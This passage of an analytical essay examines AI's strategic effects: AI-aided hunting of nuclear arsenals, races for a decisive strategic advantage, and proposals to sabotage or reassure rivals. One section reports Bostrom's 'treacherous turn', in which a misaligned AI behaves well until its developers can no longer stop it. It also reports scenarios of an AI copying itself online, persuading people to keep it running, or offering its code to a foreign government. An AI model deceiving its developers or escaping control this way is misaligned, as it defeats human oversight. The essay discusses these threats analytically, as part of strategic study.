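The attacker might instead use AI to break into the victim's command system, which Winter-Levy considers the hardest threat to assess. The attacker could not safely test its malware on the real network, because the victim might mistake the test for the start of a war. Even a successful break-in might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which may contain orders to retaliate. The captain opens it after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country.

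### Whether the hider would adapt in time

Winter-Levy thinks the result depends on whether AI progress turns into a military advantage faster than threatened states adapt. If it does, there may be a period when an attack could succeed. He accepts that this might happen if AI went from below human ability to far above it in weeks or months.

States can respond only to threats they notice. A rival would see 100,000 interceptors going into orbit and would have years to build decoys or send more submarines to sea. Pimpale suggests that an attacker might disguise some of its preparations as civilian projects, but he concedes that spies could expose them. Software is easier to hide. If an AI suddenly extracted much more information from images and signals its government already collected, other states would see no change and might not know their launchers were exposed.

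This creates a difficulty for Pimpale's plan. The improvements that are easiest to keep secret would help the attacker find weapons but wouldn't stop the ones it missed. Stopping those would require missile defences, which are the hardest part to hide. An attacker that relied on secrecy would therefore need a nearly perfect strike, because building enough defences to tolerate mistakes would probably alert its victim.

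Political hesitation would also slow the attacker. Lalwani asks her listeners to imagine telling the president that an AI system knows with 100% certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons are. He might doubt the system, and even if he believed it, he would have to stake American cities on an untested plan. Winter-Levy adds that armed forces usually take much longer to test and adopt a technology than engineers take to invent it. Hesitation and slow adoption are reasons to expect delay, but they are not physical limits.

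The sceptics have the better argument about a state that keeps many of its weapons moving and knows it is under threat. They are less convincing about a state that leaves most of its weapons at known bases in peacetime, because such a state may not have time to disperse them and may not know that it needs to.

### Fear of exposure and risky uses of AI

Horowitz argues that the more confident a state is that its second strike is secure, the less likely it is to use AI in dangerous ways, such as fully automating its early-warning system. A confident state gains too little from the extra speed to justify the risk of a malfunction, but a state that fears losing its weapons in the first few minutes of an attack may accept that risk.

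Horowitz predicts that vulnerable nuclear powers such as North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, will find automation more tempting than the United States does. Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons would fit this pattern, since Russia is weaker than the United States in conventional forces. He says there is not yet enough evidence to test the prediction, because armed forces are only beginning to bring modern AI into their nuclear systems. France, China, Britain and the United States have said they will keep AI out of key decisions about using nuclear weapons, but they could reconsider if they came to believe that an enemy could find their submarines.

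Threatened states could also respond without AI. Goldstein and Salib suggest that, despite the risk of an accident, these states might let more people order a launch or adopt automatic systems like the one Soviet designers rejected. Better search technology could therefore make nuclear war more likely even if it never found every weapon.

The searching state may misjudge its position too. According to Horowitz, people trust a new technology too much at first, too little after some failures, and eventually in line with what it can do. He warns that early on, armed forces might overestimate the advantage that AI surveillance gives them and take more risks in a crisis. His research with Lauren Kahn found that people with a little knowledge and experience of AI tend to be overconfident in it. Greater familiarity can correct this, but no government will have much experience of using AI to find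 an entire nuclear arsenal.

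## The race for a decisive strategic advantage through AI

A government might use better AI for more than finding an enemy's missiles. Some writers expect that a large enough lead in AI would let its holder overcome every rival, though nobody can yet say how. If they are right, the decisive contest is the earlier race among laboratories and states to gain that lead. That race is also a game, because each competitor can respond to the others by hiding its progress, speeding up or dropping out.

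### Bostrom's argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014). He meant technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination" (quoted in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches the most competent people at every kind of mental work. Whoever used a decisive strategic advantage could create what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order in which one decision-maker at the top can prevent any threat to its supremacy.

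His argument depends on how long the step from human-level AI to superintelligence takes. He writes the speed of that step as a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the skilled effort spent on making the AI more intelligent, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. While people do most of the work, the effort grows slowly. Once the AI does most of it, each improvement adds to the effort available for the next. Intelligence then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, but only at a steady rate if recalcitrance rises as fast as the AI's ability.

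Bostrom compares the speed of the transition to superintelligence with the usual gap between competitors. The Soviet atomic bomb came four years after the American one, and in other Cold War technology races the second country was typically months or a few years behind. If the transition takes days, one project will probably finish before the next has started, but if it takes decades, several projects will go through it together and none will be far ahead. Either outcome is possible if the transition takes an intermediate amount of time.

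Pimpale suggests in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* that, with current technology, AI self-improvement would take months or years. Early theorists imagined a program that could rewrite itself within hours, but today's systems need long training runs. Several projects might then accelerate at about the same time, which would make a decisive lead less likely.

Bostrom distinguishes between having a decisive strategic advantage and being willing to use it, but pimpale's definition requires both the ability and the plausible political will to stop everyone else from developing stronger technology. A germ that killed 99% of humanity might give a terrorist group such an advantage, but not a democracy. On this definition, the American atomic monopoly wouldn't have been decisive even with many more bombs, unless a president had been prepared to use them. Someone willing to act would also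 have reason to use the first workable method, because rivals might catch up during the wait for a better one.

### From a lead to a weapon

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that if AI starts to improve itself rapidly, "it's plausible a lead of mere months could be decisive". Those months could separate roughly human-level systems from far more capable ones. He expected the better systems to provide superhuman hacking, billions of drones, and robot factories that could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

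Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND call such inventions "wonder weapons" in *AGI's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025). They list the possibility of one appearing first among five problems that governments should prepare for, though they don't predict that it will happen. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) collects examples from both works, including cyberattacks that leave the victim unable to retaliate.

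Each weapon on these lists removes only some of an opponent's options. Thousands of interceptors would do little against a bomb delivered by lorry. pimpale therefore counts a weapon as decisive against a nuclear power only if it lets the attacker prevent or withstand retaliation. He expects the first such weapons to use technologies that experts already foresee within 20 to 50 years, since AI would reach those before anything stranger. H. G. Wells similarly described atomic bombs in 1914, three decades before anyone built one.

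Militaries also have to adopt what laboratories invent. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, reports interviews with senior national security figures, several of whom thought adoption would determine AI's military effect. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared a military that can't absorb AI to someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

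The same paper shows what might happen if armed forces did keep up. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, the field would have made a century of progress by 2040. The United States plans to build twelve new Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one went on its first patrol, the science would be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of its service life. This is an illustration, not a forecast, and it concerns scientific knowledge. Someone would still have to build the sensors and put them in the sea. Pruet and colleagues list the possibility of a decisive advantage among the questions technical research has yet to settle.

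### When the AI is the superior agent

In another version of Bostrom's argument, the AI itself gains the decisive advantage. An AI whose aims conflict with its developers' is weaker at first because they can switch it off or retrain it. It therefore has reason to behave well until they no longer can. Bostrom calls its later change in behavior the "treacherous turn". In his takeover scenario, the AI prepares in secret and acts openly only once resistance is useless. It hides its strength and aims, rather than its next move as a weaker player in matching pennies would.

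*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a state with superintelligence could end the anarchy among states and put itself in charge, but that an AI beyond human control might take charge instead. The AI could copy itself across the internet, persuade people to leave it running, or offer its code to a foreign government that had little to lose. People would have to stop it before it became superintelligent. If the AI knew this, both sides might have reason to strike first, like Schelling's householder and burglar.

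Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI, though not necessarily superintelligent AI, would emerge by 2043.

This version removes one of the restraints that may have applied in the late 1940s. Bostrom argues that a human organisation with a decisive advantage might hold back because of caution, internal disagreement or fear of what its own members would do with the power. An AI pursuing a single goal might have none of these reasons to hold back.

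### How much effort it takes to win

Economists describe a race with a contest success function, which turns each competitor's effort into a chance of winning. If one side puts in effort x and its rival puts in y, a common version gives the first side a chance of

xᵐ / (xᵐ + yᵐ).

The exponent m measures how much effort counts compared with luck.

| First side's effort | Chance of winning if m = 1 | If m = 4 | If m = 10 |
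|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more than its rival | 52% | 59% | 72% |
| Twice its rival's | 67% | 94% | 99.9% |
| Ten times its rival's | 91% | 99.99% | almost 100% |

When m is 1, this is Friedman's noisy battle, in which even a very weak side sometimes wins. As m grows, the contest approaches Colonel Blotto's rule that the larger force always wins. To have a 95% chance of winning, a side needs 19 times its rival's effort if m is 1, but just over twice as much if m is 4.

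A high m doesn't help two equal competitors, because it encourages both to spend more. Suppose they compete for a prize worth 100 and pay for their effort whether or not they win. If m is 1, each spends 25 and gains 25 on average. If m is 2, each spends 50 and gains nothing on average. Above 2, no fixed level of spending is stable. If both spent so much that neither could gain by spending slightly more, each would lose on average and would do better to quit. But if one quit, the other would cut its spending to almost nothing, and the first could then return and win with little spending. Each competitor therefore has to choose its effort at random, so a race that was supposed to end the guessing leaves each side guessing how hard the other is trying.

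Nobody has measured m for AI. Pruet and colleagues describe steady improvement in models as developers trained them with more computing power, which suggests that the side with more resources should usually win. But they also describe a breakthrough in 2024, when letting models reason for longer before answering produced an immediate jump in performance on many difficult problems. If the next advance depends on an idea like that, luck may matter more.

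### When a small lead ends the race

The formula treats a race as a single event, but real competitors can watch each other and change their plans. Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole studied this in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983). In their models, firms build up research experience while competing for a patent, and the loser gets nothing.

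If the firms can see each other's progress and neither can jump ahead suddenly, even a tiny lead may end the race. The follower can overtake only by working harder, but the leader will see this and work harder too. The follower would be spending money for nothing, so it quits at once. The leader can then slow down because it has no rival.

The follower can still win if it can get ahead before the leader reacts. It may hide its progress for a while, or the research may come in stages, so that a lucky discovery takes the follower past the leader. Suppose the leader is one step ahead with a month to go, and the prize is worth 100. Either firm can pay 20 to sprint, which gains it two extra steps. The leader loses only if the follower sprints and the leader doesn't. If the leader can see a sprint and match it, the follower never sprints. If the leader would learn of a sprint too late to match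 it, the leader has to sprint four times in five as a precaution, while the follower sprints one time in five. The follower wins only 4% of the time, but the leader's average gain falls from 100 to 80.

If sprinting costs 50 instead, each firm sprints half the time, and the follower wins a quarter of the races. The follower therefore has a better chance when sprinting costs more, because the leader is less willing to sprint as a precaution.

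AI seems closer to the open race. Competitors can test each other's released models, but they can't easily see unreleased ones or the methods behind them. Rendall and colleagues note that nobody can count AI capability the way spies count planes and missiles, and that existing tests are imprecise. Few followers seem to have quit. Amadori and colleagues found in 2025 that the number of projects openly aiming at superintelligence had risen markedly, with Meta and Alibaba among the newer entrants. This growth is weaker evidence of an open race than it looks, because a company can make money from the second-best model, whereas the loser of a patent race gets nothing.

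### Close followers and stolen models

Measured leads in AI have been short. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* compared scores on a website where users vote for the better of two models' answers. The best American model scored 9.3% higher than the best Chinese one in January 2024, but 1.7% higher in February 2025. The difference between the top two models, regardless of country, fell from 4.9% to 0.7% over roughly a year. These figures are old by the standards of the field, and voters' preferences may be a poor measure of military usefulness. Pimpale's more recent estimate of a seven-month American lead over China is easier to interpret. Comparisons like these are more reliable for released models than for unreleased ones.

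Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a lead of this size may not be enough. If AI improves gradually, each level may be only slightly more useful than the one before, so a state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. People who expect a decisive advantage often imagine instead that some level of AI will dominate every lower level.

They also give reasons to expect followers to stay close. Each further improvement may take more data and computing power than the last, so advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it. A follower can train its own model on the answers from a leader's public model, a method called distillation. It can also steal the leader's model. They cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level can resist the best-resourced government hackers. In 2025, experts generally placed AI companies at level 2 or 3, and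 moving up to level 4 or 5 would take much more than a few months of quick fixes.

A leader in the AI race can't easily offset theft by working harder. If a rival steals a copy of the leader's best model every three months and can put it to use quickly, the lead never grows much beyond three months. The rival still needs the computing power to run the model and the skill to improve it. Better AI might also help companies defend themselves, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that nobody knows whether it will help attackers or defenders more.

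### Whether AI research widens a lead

The usual reply is that past leads were short because people did the research, and that once AI can do it, the leader will have the best AI researchers and will use them to build better ones. According to Amadori and colleagues, people who expect one state to dominate through AI believe that from then on the gap could only grow. Anthropic made a similar prediction in a pitch deck, which said that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". The deck was meant to attract investors, so it is not strong evidence for this.

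The leader's advantage in capability could grow even if its lead in time stays the same. Suppose that AI capability doubles every year and that a follower is on the same path six months behind. The leader is then about 1.4 times as capable. If AI research speeds up so much that capability doubles every month, the same six-month lead makes the leader 64 times as capable. This supports Aschenbrenner's claim that a few months could matter much more than before.

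To extend its lead, the leader has to improve faster than its followers. It might do this by running more AI researchers on more chips, provided it can keep their discoveries secret. If two competitors start with equal capability, and one doubles its capability every four months while the other takes six, the slower one will need 18 months to reach the level the faster one reaches in 12. The lead grows from nothing to six months in the first year, and it will keep growing. Theft and distillation reduce the lead by bringing the follower back near the leader's level.

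A leader also has to use its advantage to disarm its rivals before they catch up. To prepare a disarming nuclear strike within a seven-month lead, it would have to work about 3.4 to 8.6 times as fast as Pimpale expects. AI might speed up weapons design that much, but perhaps not the construction of factories and satellites.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also object that, even if AI does accelerate its own development, a decisive advantage benefits a government only if the government controls its AI. Very rapid progress makes a loss of control more likely, so a fast enough race might give one project an overwhelming lead that no human could use.

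If AI begins to improve itself, leads may not stay as short as they have been in recent years. But to win everything, whoever is ahead at that point would also have to keep its secrets, build weapons in time and control its AI.

### Deploying first when failure would ruin everyone

If an uncontrolled AI would be a catastrophe for everyone, competitors might be expected to slow down. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference. In the model, two states can each deploy an AI worth V, at a cost of I. It works safely with probability π, and otherwise both states lose D. In the simplest case, the loser of the race gets nothing from an AI that works. A state that deploys first can expect

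πV − (1 − π)D − I,

whereas one whose rival deploys first can expect −(1 − π)D. The possible catastrophe appears in both expressions, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Deploying first is better whenever V is above I/π.

Suppose the AI would be worth 100, deploying it costs 10, it has an 80% chance of being safe, and each state would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. A state that deploys loses 130 on average, but one that lets its rival deploy loses 200. Each would therefore rather go first, although both would be better off if neither did. A state with no rival would wait until the AI was worth more than 262.5, but in the race it will deploy for anything above 12.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the loss from a catastrophe doubled, the top of the range would rise to 512.5 and the bottom would stay at 12.5.

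The equivalent threshold for a nuclear first strike is (I + (1 − π)D)/π, where π is now the chance of disarming the enemy and D is the damage from retaliation if the strike fails. Here a more destructive war does make an attack less attractive. Tan's explanation for the contrast is that a state that waits in a nuclear standoff survives because its second strike deters the enemy, whereas the loser of an AI race has no credible second strike.

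The result depends on two assumptions, and the lack of a second strike is only one of them. The calculation for AI assumes that the rival will certainly deploy if a state waits, while the nuclear one assumes that the enemy will do nothing. If the rival deploys with probability ρ, the threshold becomes

V > (I + (1 − ρ)(1 − π)D)/π.

This gives the formula for the AI race when ρ is 1 and the nuclear formula when ρ is 0. In the example, the threshold is 37.5 if the rival has a 90% chance of deploying and 137.5 if the chance is 50%. A worse catastrophe raises both thresholds, so the danger deters a state that thinks its rival might hold back. But a nuclear state that is certain its enemy is about to attack gains little safety by waiting.

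Suppose that the rival will certainly deploy, but that the loser of the race can still retaliate. If the AI works and the winner has a 10% chance of suffering damage of 1,000 in return, the threshold for deploying rises from 12.5 to 112.5. The harm from an AI catastrophe still cancels out, but the harm from retaliation doesn't, because a state avoids it by not going first. Tan assumes that superintelligence would make such retaliation impossible, even from hidden submarines and mobile missiles, which Fearon and other sceptics dispute. However, a threat to start a nuclear war because a rival has switched on an AI may be hard to believe, so keeping the weapons would not by itself restore deterrence.

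Another result in the model seems more robust. A state that trusts its own safety measures more than its rival's has an extra reason to deploy first, and that reason grows with how harmful a catastrophe would be. If it puts its own chance of success at 80% and its rival's at 70%, deploying first appears to prevent a loss of 100 on average. In the example, it would deploy even an AI worth nothing to it. Both states may reason this way, though at least one must be wrong about whose AI is safer.

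Tan proposes that the winner share its gains with the loser. But in the example, the loser would have to receive about 49% of the value before the states raced as cautiously as a planner looking after both would want. A share of 25% would only raise the threshold from 12.5 to 25. The commitment problem would also remain, because the winner would have to keep its promise after gaining the power to break it.

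### When pausing is in a state's interest

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a more hopeful conclusion. In their model, each of two states can race or pause to make its AI safe. Racing improves a state's chance of getting superintelligence first, but if a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. Each state's chance of winning follows the same kind of contest success function as above, if the difference in capability is measured as the logarithm of the ratio of the two states' efforts.

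A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe is a loss of C. The table shows how large C must be before a state does better by pausing, assuming the two states are equally capable.

| Assumptions | If its rival pauses | If its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, m = 10 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, m = 5 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Safe loser keeps 30% of the value, m = 10 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, and both pause if it is more than 8.9 times as bad. Between those values, each state will pause if it trusts the other to do the same. Pausing is easier when luck plays a larger part in the contest or victory is less complete.

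The size of the catastrophe matters in this model because a state that pauses makes the world somewhat safer. In the first row, the risk is 15% if both states race and zero if both pause. If only one pauses, the pausing state still has an 18% chance of winning safely, so the overall risk falls to about 12%. In Tan's model, by contrast, a state that drops out of the race does not change the risk.

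The stronger state may also have reason to pause when the weaker one doesn't. Suppose a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good, m is 10, and the leader would win 90% of the time if both states made the same choice. The leader does better to pause, since it will probably win anyway, while the follower does better to race, because this raises its chance of winning from 10% to 33%. Roussel and colleagues call this "Subversion". It complicates Aschenbrenner's suggestion that the United States could use part of a healthy lead to work on safety, because each month the leader gives up may encourage its rival to take more risks.

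The model has only one round, so neither state can respond when it sees the other racing, and both agree on how bad a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues believe that governments are becoming more worried, but much of their evidence is from 2023 and 2024, including President Joe Biden's order on AI safety, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Rendall and colleagues quote Trump's more recent view that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and find that his administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would remain under control.

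Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simpler table of outcomes to argue that racing is against a state's own interest. To reflect the dangers of a race and doubts about the prize, they give each state a payoff of 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, although with these numbers racing is never worse than holding back and is better if the other state races. Their case therefore depends on the claim that racing provokes the rival to race too. If the rival would certainly respond that way, a state does better to hold back as long as the chance that the rival would race anyway is below two thirds. They intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes, so this threshold is only illustrative.

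Whether China is already racing therefore matters. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that it is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and they cite research that traces claims of a race almost entirely to American sources. They also point out that the United States has allowed some sales of advanced Nvidia chips to China, which would be odd if it believed that the winner would rule the world. However, public evidence can't rule out a secret programme, and China might start racing because Americans insist that it already is.

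Rendall and colleagues see a larger gap in Aschenbrenner's plan, which assumes that the United States could reach superintelligence without China attacking first, and could then intimidate or disarm China without suffering unacceptable damage. They doubt that either country would start a war with a nuclear power over research that looks harmless, particularly while many officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. But if one side's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly, they think the other might risk nuclear war to stop it, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba. The lagging country would probably look first for a less dangerous way to slow the leader down.

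## Sabotage of a leading AI project by its rivals

A country falling behind in AI could try to slow the leader down by sabotage. At first, the leader's project to build superintelligence consists of buildings, chips and people, which are far easier to attack than a finished superintelligence would be. If a weaker side could destroy the leader's option of building superintelligence in time, it would never have to face a superior opponent. But the leader can hide or protect its project, and it can try to convince its rivals that they don't need to attack.

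### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage any state's bid for sole control of superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang has since become Meta's chief AI officer.

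The argument for sabotage is that a rival has reason to stop the leading project whether or not the leader can control its superintelligence. If the leader keeps control, it may gain a decisive strategic advantage and dominate the rival. If it loses control, the AI may threaten everyone. Only one rival has to act on this reasoning for the project to be attacked. If three rivals each have an independent 30% chance of attacking, the chance of at least one attack is 66%.

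Hendrycks and colleagues list the possible attacks in order of escalation. The first is espionage to find out what the project is doing. The next is covert sabotage, which makes the AI's training go badly without revealing that anyone interfered. Open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply follow, and then physical attacks on the same targets. The last step is wider hostilities, including threats against things unrelated to AI. They think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

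In their view, MAIM is already the default because AI projects are easy to attack and hard to protect. No country can currently defend a data centre above ground from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and raise the cost to several hundred billion dollars. It would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees, and a rival could attack it during construction.

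They expect that keeping the standoff stable will take effort. They recommend that governments tell each other what would provoke each step on the ladder, keep large data centres away from cities, and agree not to fortify them, much as the superpowers agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. Inspections would help rivals tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. AI systems might eventually do the inspecting, since they could report whether a site was following the rules without revealing its secrets.

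MAIM's name imitates mutual assured destruction, but a state that follows it attacks before the danger arrives instead of deterring an attack by promising to retaliate afterwards. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. In Schelling's terms, the threat of sabotage is coercion, and the sabotage itself is brute force. A state can therefore still try to stop the project if its threat fails, whereas it could only take revenge after a failed nuclear threat.

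Hendrycks and Khoja were replying to several critics, including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney. Delaney later collected the strongest arguments on both sides, not all of which he endorses, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). For simplicity, he assumes that the United States is the leader and China is the saboteur.

### Seeing a dangerous project in time

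China might not recognise the danger until it is too late. According to Delaney, influential people in China seem more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence. A sudden breakthrough could catch them unprepared, and predicting what a new technology will do is much harder than spying on the people building it. Even fully automated AI research, the most obvious warning sign, would probably arrive gradually. If the United States expanded its projects in small steps, China might never see a point at which an attack was clearly warranted.

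Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts put months or years between fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which would give rivals time to respond. Intelligence agencies already have the job of spying on rivals, and most AI laboratories have lax security. Inspections would also let governments agree on earlier warning signs.

They are probably right that China could get the information, since the ratings that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite put AI companies' security in 2025 well below what would stop a determined government. But there is evidence for Delaney's worry that China might misjudge what it learned. The Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) cites four attendees of US-China talks in Switzerland in 2024, who said the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical.

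A rival could also make the opposite mistake and attack a harmless project. Suppose that one large AI project in ten is dangerous, and that spies recognise a dangerous project 90% of the time but also raise the alarm over 10% of harmless ones. Half of their alarms would then be false. If inspections cut false alarms to 1% of harmless projects, only about one alarm in eleven would be false.

A government that wants rivals to judge its projects correctly has to leave them some way to observe those projects. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should not want AI companies to become secure enough to keep out the best-resourced governments. This is in tension with Hendrycks and colleagues' aim of stopping terrorists from stealing models. An intermediate level of security might achieve both aims, but only if no government passed on a stolen model.

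### Delaying it for long enough

Delaney counts sabotage as successful if it sets American AI back by at least six months. He notes that the United States might continue in fortified underground data centres or spread a model's training over many sites. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the hardware is too large and gives off too much heat to hide underground easily. They add that the supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. The leader could improve its defences, but this would take time and money away from the race.

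A first attack on an unprepared project would therefore have a good chance of causing a serious delay. A data centre is a large, fixed building, like the Osirak reactor, and it is useless without electricity, chips and trustworthy staff. If a project depends on five such things, and a rival has an independent 30% chance of disrupting each, the chance of disrupting at least one is 83%. Like the defender in the one-front version of Colonel Blotto, the leader has to hold every front.

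The leader can reverse these roles by running several projects. If the outcomes are independent, a rival with an 83% chance of stopping any one project has a 58% chance of stopping them all if there are three, and a 16% chance if there are ten. Several American companies already develop advanced AI separately. But they buy many of their chips from the same suppliers, so an attack on a supplier could delay them all at once.

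Past attacks suggest that later attempts would be harder. Iraq scattered its nuclear programme after the Osirak raid, and Iran's uranium apparently survived the bombing of its enrichment plants. A trained AI model is easier to save than uranium, because its developers can keep copies elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that sabotage would delay superintelligence for some years, until governments could agree on a more stable, verifiable arrangement.

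A six-month delay would remove most of a seven-month lead, but only if China kept developing its own AI in the meantime. Delaney thinks this would probably make the United States escalate. He expects that a China worried enough to sabotage American AI would also be willing to limit its own in exchange for an American slowdown.

### Making the threat believable

Delaney thinks the United States might take a Chinese threat of sabotage for a bluff, because China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. Governments also have no tradition of bombing each other's civilian AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a state can show it is serious by escalating one step at a time. They add that a threat can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that threshold by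 taking down the American power grid.

The power grid is weak evidence, because other countries may never have wanted to attack it. Rivals of a leader in AI, by contrast, would have to make it stop something it was already doing and badly wanted to finish, which is closer to compellence than to deterrence and so probably harder. Hendrycks and Khoja also concede that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect opinion to change, pointing out that nuclear deterrence would have sounded absurd in 1930. For now, the evidence supports Delaney's doubts.

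Even a believable threat might not stop the leader. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who argue that a leader that gives up loses the project, which is essentially what it would lose in an attack. Suppose a successful project is worth 100 to the leader and stopping is worth 0. If the leader would lose only the project to sabotage, it should keep going even with a 99% chance of failing. If it would also lose 25 in wasted money and equipment, it should stop once the chance of sabotage is above 80%.

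Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would still be useful, because the leader would have to spend money on defences and might choose safer methods. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would also know that it intended to dominate them. These benefits are real, but they would not make the leader stop. To do that, a rival would probably have to threaten more than the project, which would make retaliation more likely.

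### The cost of retaliation

Delaney argues that China may hold back because it fears US retaliation, especially for a physical attack on American soil. AI data centres support the economy and the armed forces, so an attack on them might look more hostile than China intended. Nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct wars with each other.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM "doesn't depend on retaliation", because a state can disable a dangerous project without waiting for an attack. They also argue that the risk of sabotage can deter a leader who would never find out who was responsible. This explains how the saboteur's threat could work, but it doesn't remove the saboteur's fear of retaliation. Anonymity would reduce that fear, at least for a cyberattack, but a state that wants its early attacks to serve as warnings has to let the leader know who carried them out.

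A country that expected to lose its independence might take large risks to prevent it. Suppose that China rates the harm of this loss at 100, puts the chance that an American project will cause it at 30%, and could reduce that chance to 10% through sabotage. It should sabotage the project if the expected harm from retaliation is less than 20. A covert cyberattack might meet this condition, and Delaney accepts that governments have come to treat cyberattacks as normal. A missile strike that could lead to nuclear war probably wouldn't.

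Delaney estimates about a 70% chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he thinks there is a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25% for the argument as a whole. On his estimates, the chance of a delay of at least six months is higher, at 42%, because it doesn't require the United States to back down. His three estimates are personal judgements. If each were ten points higher, the overall result would be 39%, and if each were ten points lower, it would be 15%.

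### Reassuring rivals instead

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explore the opposite approach, in which the leader convinces its rivals that there is no threat to prevent. The United States would commit to not threatening the survival of other countries, even if AI made this easy. But it could break this promise once it was stronger, which is the commitment problem behind preventive war. They add that its intentions might also change, because new people took charge or because power changed the people already there.

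If the United States gave something up in advance to avoid a preventive war, its rivals would learn very little about whether it was peaceful. Suppose that avoiding the war is worth 50 to a peaceful United States and 150 to an aggressive one that plans to dominate its rivals later. The aggressive one would give up anything that the peaceful one would, so rivals couldn't tell them apart this way. A deposit that the United States lost only if it attacked would be more informative. In this example, domination is worth an extra 100 to the aggressive United States, so a deposit worth more than 100 would remove the temptation to attack. If AI made domination ten times as valuable, the deposit would also have to be ten times as large.

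Patell and Guest suggest that the United States offer AI chips as a deposit by keeping many of its chips in a country it doesn't control and using them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. This would deliberately create the kind of vulnerability that MAIM depends on.

The table compares this idea with other measures they discuss. They regard the last two as speculative.

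| Measure | What a rival could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy and public promises | Whether officials repeat the promises and act on them | A dominant United States could break its word |
| Writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules for AI systems | The published rules and how released models behave | Secret models might follow different rules |
| Giving Congress more control over first strikes and covert action | The text of the law | A president might find a loophole |
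| Keeping AI chips in another country | How many chips the host holds | The deposit might be too small, or the United States might take it back by force |
| Weapons that can fire only in response to aggression | The design, if inspectors could examine it | The United States might have other weapons |

Loopholes could be a serious problem for the legal measures. One past bill on war powers covered only combat operations lasting more than a week, and an AI-enabled first strike might be over much sooner.

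The strongest reassurance would be a guarantee that American AI could not, or would not, help to overpower another country. Rivals would have to verify this for every advanced system they knew about and confirm that no others existed. To check the known systems, they would need access to models that the United States wants to keep secret. Anyone who has a model can also cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse requests. To rule out unknown systems, rivals might have to track large amounts of computing power across the country. Even then, a permitted AI might invent something with military uses or help to build a successor without the same limits.

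Patell and Guest accept that these measures would probably not reassure a rival that was certain the United States would gain a decisive advantage. They argue that real governments are less certain and so easier to reassure. Suppose a rival would go to war if it saw more than a 10% chance of losing its independence. If it were certain that the United States would gain a decisive advantage, the United States would have to convince it that the chance of misuse was below 10%. But if the rival saw a 50% chance that such an advantage was possible, and a 50% chance that the United States would then get it, the chance of misuse would only have to be below 40%.

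Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that American promises to use superintelligence peacefully would reassure a rival such as Russia. This is a good objection to promises alone, which Patell and Guest also consider weak, but it is less convincing against a combination of measures that the United States would lose something by violating.

### Where the United States and China stand

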